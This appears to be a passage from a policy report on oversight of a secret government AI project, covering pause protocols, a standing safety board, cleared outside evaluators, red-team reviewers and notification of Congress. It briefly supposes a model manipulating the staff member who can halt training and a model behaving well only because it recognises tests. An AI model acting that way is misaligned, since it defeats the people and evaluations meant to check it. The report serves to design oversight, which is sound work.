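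| Feature | What it would do | People outside the project's chain of command |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Makes technical teams report dangerous abilities and gives dissenters a hearing | The board and senior officials receive the reports |
| Pause protocols | Let any technical employee halt a training run | The board decides on a long pause |
| Board oversight | Approves or forbids large training runs and risky internal uses of a model | Experts chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate |
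| Audit and risk monitoring | Tests the project's safety methods and estimates the chance of catastrophe | Possibly a special inspector general |
| Geopolitics division | Tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises | Possibly an office in the Defense Department |
| Verification project | Develops ways to check compliance with a future AI treaty | A national laboratory, chip makers and perhaps foreign governments |
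| Automated research plan | Limits how far AI may speed up the project's own research | The board approves the plan |

The board and the special inspector general matter most for independent review. The geopolitics division and the verification project also involve outsiders, but those outsiders would not examine whether the project's model was safe. Most of the other features ultimately depend on the board, so weakening the board would badly weaken the whole scheme.

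Her pause protocol would have suited the engineer's case. An employee who saw an imminent danger could stop the training run through one designated colleague, whom the project would keep away from the model so that the model could not manipulate him. The employee might have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and if they could not resolve the matter, the board would decide. Before training resumed, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step was acceptably safe. The board could approve the safety case only by a supermajority.

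For less urgent disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows a process from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American civilian reactors. A panel of three people, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, would examine the complaint. A representative could argue her case to keep her anonymous. This would barely weaken secrecy, since everyone involved could already have a clearance. But if only four people in a small project had seen the evidence, her manager could easily guess who had complained.

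A spy could abuse a rule that lets junior staff halt a run. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks requiring senior approval for longer pauses limits the harm, but she also offers a weaker version in which staff may only request a halt. Leaders would probably choose the weaker version after an attack, and it would fail if the danger developed faster than reviewers could answer a request.

Hastings-Woodhouse also admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's. If the board enforced its standard honestly, the project would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. The president might not accept this, especially just after Chinese sabotage, which makes the geopolitics division more important. She would keep it separate from the developers so that they could not exaggerate a rival's progress to justify haste. Several Manhattan Project scientists later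 concluded that inflated estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own project less cautious.

### Outside evaluators and a standing board

The government could give clearances to evaluators like those now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. If they had access during training, they could find faults that the project's own tests had missed, and staff could bring them concerns that managers had dismissed. Since the evaluators could not publish their findings, they would need to report to a body that could act on them, such as a board or a congressional committee.

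After an attack, these evaluators would be among the first suspects, because they would be outsiders who had seen much of the project. Security officers could suspend their clearances or rule that they did not need to know about a new site. One safeguard would be to let a different agency control their clearances and to stop training if the project shut them all out for more than a few days. The officers could still examine the evaluators' computers and notes, much as the IAEA let Iranian officers take apart one of its cameras after the sabotage at Karaj.

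A standing safety board would be better at spotting slow failures, such as unanswered warnings or a run of small incidents. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with membership modeled on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but with binding decisions. The board could also publish the number of runs it had reviewed, the number it had stopped and the number of its recommendations the project had ignored. These figures would not help anyone build a model, although news of a long pause might encourage a rival to speed up.

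Presidents can weaken such a board by leaving seats empty, as the nuclear board's recent history shows. If large training runs legally required the board's approval, an empty board would delay the project, which would give the president a strong reason to fill it. He might fill it with people who would approve everything, and Senate confirmation would only partly prevent that. After an attack, he would probably ask for a waiver of the approval requirement. Congress could make any waiver expire after 30 days unless it voted to renew it.

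### Reviewers inside the project

The project could assign a second team to look for flaws in its safety claims. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which tries to show how the company's own safety methods could fail. Such a team might discover that a model behaves well only because it recognises the tests. Few additional people would need to know the secret, but the team may share the developers' assumptions, and managers could reassign it to urgent work after an attack.

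People paid to disagree can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet military strength. Team B concluded that the estimates were too low, but some of its claims proved greatly exaggerated, and its findings leaked to the press. A second AI team would need to show its evidence to someone able to judge between the two sides.

The simplest rule would forbid project managers from removing safety staff. It would keep the people most likely to find faults. In the earlier example of a project cut to 150 people, keeping all the safety staff more than doubled the chance of a report. The rule would not reduce secrecy, because these people would already know the project's secrets.

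A manager could get around the rule by asking security officers to suspend a troublesome reviewer's clearance, or by keeping her in her post but not inviting her to meetings. The rule would therefore have to cover clearances and access to data. Security officers must be able to remove a suspected spy at once, but the rule could require them to justify the suspension to an outside panel within two weeks and accept a replacement whom the managers had not chosen. Staff who do not answer to local managers can work in secret, as they do at Naval Reactors.

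### Telling Congress

The law could require the project to notify Congress before it trained a much larger model and whenever it overruled a safety warning or removed an outside reviewer. The notices would reveal little about how the models worked, and the requirement would catch leaders who hid bad news from everyone outside the executive branch.

But legislators may not understand what they are told. For especially sensitive covert operations, presidents may inform only eight congressional leaders. After the attacks of September 2001, the executive branch also let only a small group know about a secret NSA surveillance program. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney after a 2003 briefing that he could not evaluate the program because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. An AI project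 could likewise satisfy a notification rule by briefing legislators who cannot evaluate it, particularly after an attack gave it a reason to limit the audience. Congress would need at least a few technical advisers with permanent clearances.

### More sight of automated research

Several proposals from 2026 would tell outsiders more about AI that helps build new AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Another proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports on internal models that showed, unprompted, that they could automate or greatly speed up AI research.

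The FRONTIER Act would also have independent organisations review developers' work (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but its original version would replace state safety laws such as California's. Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, was revising it in November. Her version would override only weaker state laws and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

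Fist and colleagues would go further, asking companies to voluntarily tell the public how well AI performs particular research tasks and how much of their own research they have automated. They would reserve legal mandates for subjects such as risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection.

The main objection to these measures is that every added reader might leak. For a rough estimate of that risk, suppose each of 150 people in a secret project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking something serious in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 14 percent, and adding ten outside reviewers with the same chance would raise it to about 15 percent. If each reviewer had a 1 in 50 chance of reporting a dangerous flaw, and each of the 150 had a 1 in 1,000 chance, adding the reviewers would also raise the chance of at least one report from about 14 to 30 percent.

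The reviewers might be riskier than that, because they would see more than most engineers do, and foreign spies would try hard to recruit them. If they were ten times as likely to leak, the chance of a leak would rise to 22 percent. These numbers are invented, so we can't use them to decide whether review is worth the risk, but they illustrate why the decision depends on what a reviewer could leak. A reviewer who reads test results on the project's own computers doesn't need a copy of the weights or a full description of the training method.

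Fist and colleagues partly answer the objection by saying that leading companies in the United States and China probably already know most of the general technical facts. They make an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies do not understand. A classified project could describe almost anything as such a breakthrough, so someone else would have to check its claims. SB 53 has a modest version of this check. A company may remove sensitive passages from the safety documents it publishes, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years. A secret project could give the full text to its safety board at once.
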